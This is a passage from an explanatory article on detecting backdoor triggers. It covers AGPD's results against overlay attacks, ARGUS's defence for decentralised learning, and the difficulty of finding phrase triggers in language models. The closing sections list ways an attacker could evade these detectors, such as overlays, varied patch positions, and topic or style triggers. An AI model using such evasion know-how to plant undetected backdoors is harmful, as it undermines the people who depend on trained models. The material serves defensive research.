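| 10% | 12.1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 51.2 | 99.5 | 11.0 |
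| 30% | 88.3 | 99.96 | 0.9 |

At 10% opacity, AGPD found none of the poisoned images, but the attack hardly worked. With a single distant image as the second reference, AGPD missed all three attacks, even though the strongest succeeded 88% of the time. Using more reference images let it catch nearly everything.

### Checking whether several searches agree

In decentralised learning, many computers train a model together by exchanging updates with their neighbours, without a central server. An attacker can join the network and send backdoored updates. In one example from *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026), one attacker among 16 computers raised the average attack success rate on the honest computers' models to over 60%.

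ARGUS has each honest computer search every update it receives for a trigger. These searches produce many false alarms because each computer has different data. If one neighbour has mostly pictures of ships, its update will naturally make the model more likely to answer "ship", which can look like a backdoor.

ARGUS therefore collects the patterns that the sender's other neighbours recovered from the same update. A planted trigger should produce similar patterns in each search, while accidental patterns depend on the data used and look like scattered noise. ARGUS rejects the update only if enough neighbours found a similar pattern, and it permanently excludes senders whose updates it keeps rejecting.

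ARGUS compares patterns by keeping only the strongest pixels in each and measuring how similar their spatial structure is. On CIFAR-10, it keeps 51 pixels, about 5% of the image. The defender can set the similarity threshold before training by generating random patterns and measuring how often they resemble one another by chance.

On three image datasets, ARGUS reduced attack success rates from over 70% to below 7%. Accuracy on clean images stayed within 5 percentage points of the accuracy achieved by a defence that was given the identities of the malicious computers.

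ARGUS checks whether the patterns recovered by different computers match, rather than whether a pattern is abnormally small, but it is designed mainly for small, connected patches in which all the attackers use the same trigger. With an overlay, the strongest 5% of pixels might differ from one search to the next. If an attacker varied the patch's position during training, honest computers might also recover it in different places, so their patterns would no longer match.

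### Phrases as triggers

In a language model, the size of a trigger is the length of a phrase, and its location is where the phrase appears in the text. Longer phrases are harder to find by trying every possibility, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows 2.5 billion two-token phrases and 125 trillion three-token phrases. The search also can't change a token gradually, as it can a pixel's colour. It can instead use the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, but the result may not correspond to any real phrase. Wang and colleagues suggest extending UNICORN to words, tokens and embeddings, but leave this to future work. Even a method that handled every phrase length would miss a trigger with no fixed wording, such as a topic or a style of writing.
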